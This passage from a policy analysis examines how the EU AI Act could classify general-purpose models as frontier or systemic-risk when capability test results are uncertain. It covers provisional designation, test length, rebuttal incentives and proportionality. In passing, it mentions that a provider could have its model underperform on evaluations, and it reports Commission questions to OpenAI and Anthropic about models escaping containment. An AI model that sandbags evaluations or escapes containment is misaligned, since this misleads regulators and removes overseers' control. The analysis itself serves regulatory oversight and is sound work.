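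Capacity is another constraint. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed office would do better to reserve long tests for cases where the result could change its decision.

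### Provisional classification

A regulator could classify the model for a limited period, then test it again and make a new decision. This suits a fast-moving frontier because a model that matches it today will probably soon fall behind. If the best time horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates, a model that matches it in June and does not improve will have a time horizon 62% shorter than the best by December.

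The Act has part of such a procedure. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model six months after its designation under Article 52(4), and again six months after a refusal to lift the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. Under Article 52(5), the Commission must consider the request and "may decide to reassess" the model, but it does not have to.

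A new frontier model should count as a new reason. A longer test of an unchanged model is a less clear case, because it would provide new evidence about the same ability. The Commission could resolve this by stating in the designation that it relied on an imprecise result and that a test of a specified length would count as a new reason.

This procedure applies to designated models. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines provides an equivalent for a provider that loses a rebuttal, so an unresolved result could leave its model in the class after the frontier has moved far ahead. The Commission could offer these providers the same six-month review in its guidelines, if the Act allows it, or lawmakers could add one.

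A designation could also expire automatically unless the Commission renews it with new evidence. The Commission would then have to justify keeping the duties, whereas the provider currently has to justify ending them. An expiry date would suit designations based on a probable match, but it would also give the provider a reason to delay the next test. The period should therefore lengthen if the provider withholds access.

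### Who gains from a weak test

In a designation, an unresolved result favours the provider. Suppose the Commission has to rely on a 50-question test because the provider offers nothing longer. The standard error doubles to 5.6 points, and the Commission can show a match only if the candidate scores at least 4.2 points above the reference model. A provider that expects a designation therefore has reason to publish few results and offer little access.

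An unresolved result in a rebuttal hurts the provider, so the provider has a reason to run a long test. But the provider also gains from a low score. If its model is exactly at the five-point margin, one test gives it a 5% chance of a successful rebuttal. If it runs the test on five separate sets of questions and submits only the lowest score, that chance rises to 23%. It could also lower the score by choosing an unfavourable prompt or having the model underperform.

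The Commission also has an incentive to prescribe a short official test, because it could then easily defend the presumption without showing anything about the model. A provider whose model is truly eight points behind would win its rebuttal only 28% of the time on 198 questions, compared with 96% on 2,000. A regulator that puts the burden of proof on providers should therefore let them use a test long enough to meet it.

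Both sides need to agree on the test before anyone sees a score. They should record:

- the reference model, the parity margin and the error rate
- the questions or how to draw them, and the number of runs
- the prompts, tools and token limits
- the treatment of blank answers, crashes and cheating
- the formula for the final interval

The regulator can set a minimum test length by working out how often a test of a given length would show that two equally capable models match. An 80% chance of showing this requires the 380 questions calculated above. The regulator should also require the provider to submit every run, including abandoned ones.

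A fixed plan can still let the regulator add questions. The regulator can split the 5% error rate equally between two stages and use 1.96 standard errors instead of 1.645 at each. Testing stops if the first stage gives a clear result. Otherwise, the regulator adds the number of questions agreed in advance and checks the result once more. This keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%, unlike stopping whenever the result looks favourable.

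Such a plan helps only if someone can check the results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published by the AI Office, covers evaluators' qualifications and independence. The letter and the report both concern models already in the systemic-risk class, but an independent evaluator would be at least as useful for deciding which models belong there.

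### Developers that could not rule out a threshold

AI companies have faced the same choice under their own safety policies. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, so it applied the protections as a precaution, continued testing, and said it might later remove them.

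OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached the "High" level for biological capabilities in its safety framework, but it treated the system as "High" as a precaution and activated the safeguards for that level. These included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people used it.

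Both companies applied protections before they had proof, which amounts to provisional classification. But they were asking whether a model had reached a fixed level of danger, while Article 3(64) requires a comparison with other models. They also chose their own thresholds, knew how much the protections would burden them and could reverse their decisions. A company that is too cautious bears most of the burden itself, while a regulator places it on someone else. The cases support the view that provisional classification is workable, but they do not show that a regulator may impose it on the same evidence.

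### Proportionality and legal certainty

A provider could object that heavy duties are disproportionate for a model that nobody has shown to be at the frontier. Under the general principle of proportionality in EU law, a measure may not go further than its aim requires. The objection is strongest for a small provider whose model barely exceeds the compute threshold, since testing and security would take a larger share of its budget.

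The Commission can answer part of this objection by adjusting what it requires after classification. Its guidelines call for risk measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate to the systemic risks", so the provider of a borderline model need not face the strictest version of every duty. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes a recommendation to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A provider would then have less to do for risks that older models already pose. But some costs, such as that of protecting the model from theft, are hard to reduce.

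Legal certainty requires that companies can foresee their obligations. A provider cannot foresee a random test score, and its competitors can move the frontier while its model is still in training. A published margin, reference model and guard band make the rules predictable, even though the score remains uncertain. For the reference model, the Commission could use the best model on a fixed date before the notification, so that a competitor's later release would not change the case. The test in its guidelines is already whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification".

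A provider can also object that it has to prove a negative. It can show that its model failed a set of tasks, but it cannot rule out that another prompt or tool would have produced a better result. If the provider follows an agreed procedure that includes a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities, the regulator should not also require it to rule out every method that someone might discover later. The duty to notify the Commission of substantial changes covers such discoveries.

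### EU practice by December 2026

Providers could not yet rely on a settled practice. The AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 contains the original compute threshold and no capability benchmarks. That text might omit a delegated act adopted after that date, but the Commission's later accounts of its work do not mention one.

The AI Office's first formal steps concerned other duties. Mondaq reported that on 29 August the office sent providers of general-purpose models binding requests for information about safety and security, and asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In November, the European Commission reported that its scientific panel had contributed to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still defining its first work on evaluations. The Commission's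 report mentions no panel alert that could lead to a designation, and no designation based on capabilities.

There was also no publicly known case of an accepted rebuttal, and no sign that the Commission had replaced its July 2025 guidelines. An accepted rebuttal could go unnoticed, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not its decisions on rebuttals. A successful provider's model would be missing from the list, and other providers would not learn how large a shortfall had been enough for the rebuttal to succeed.
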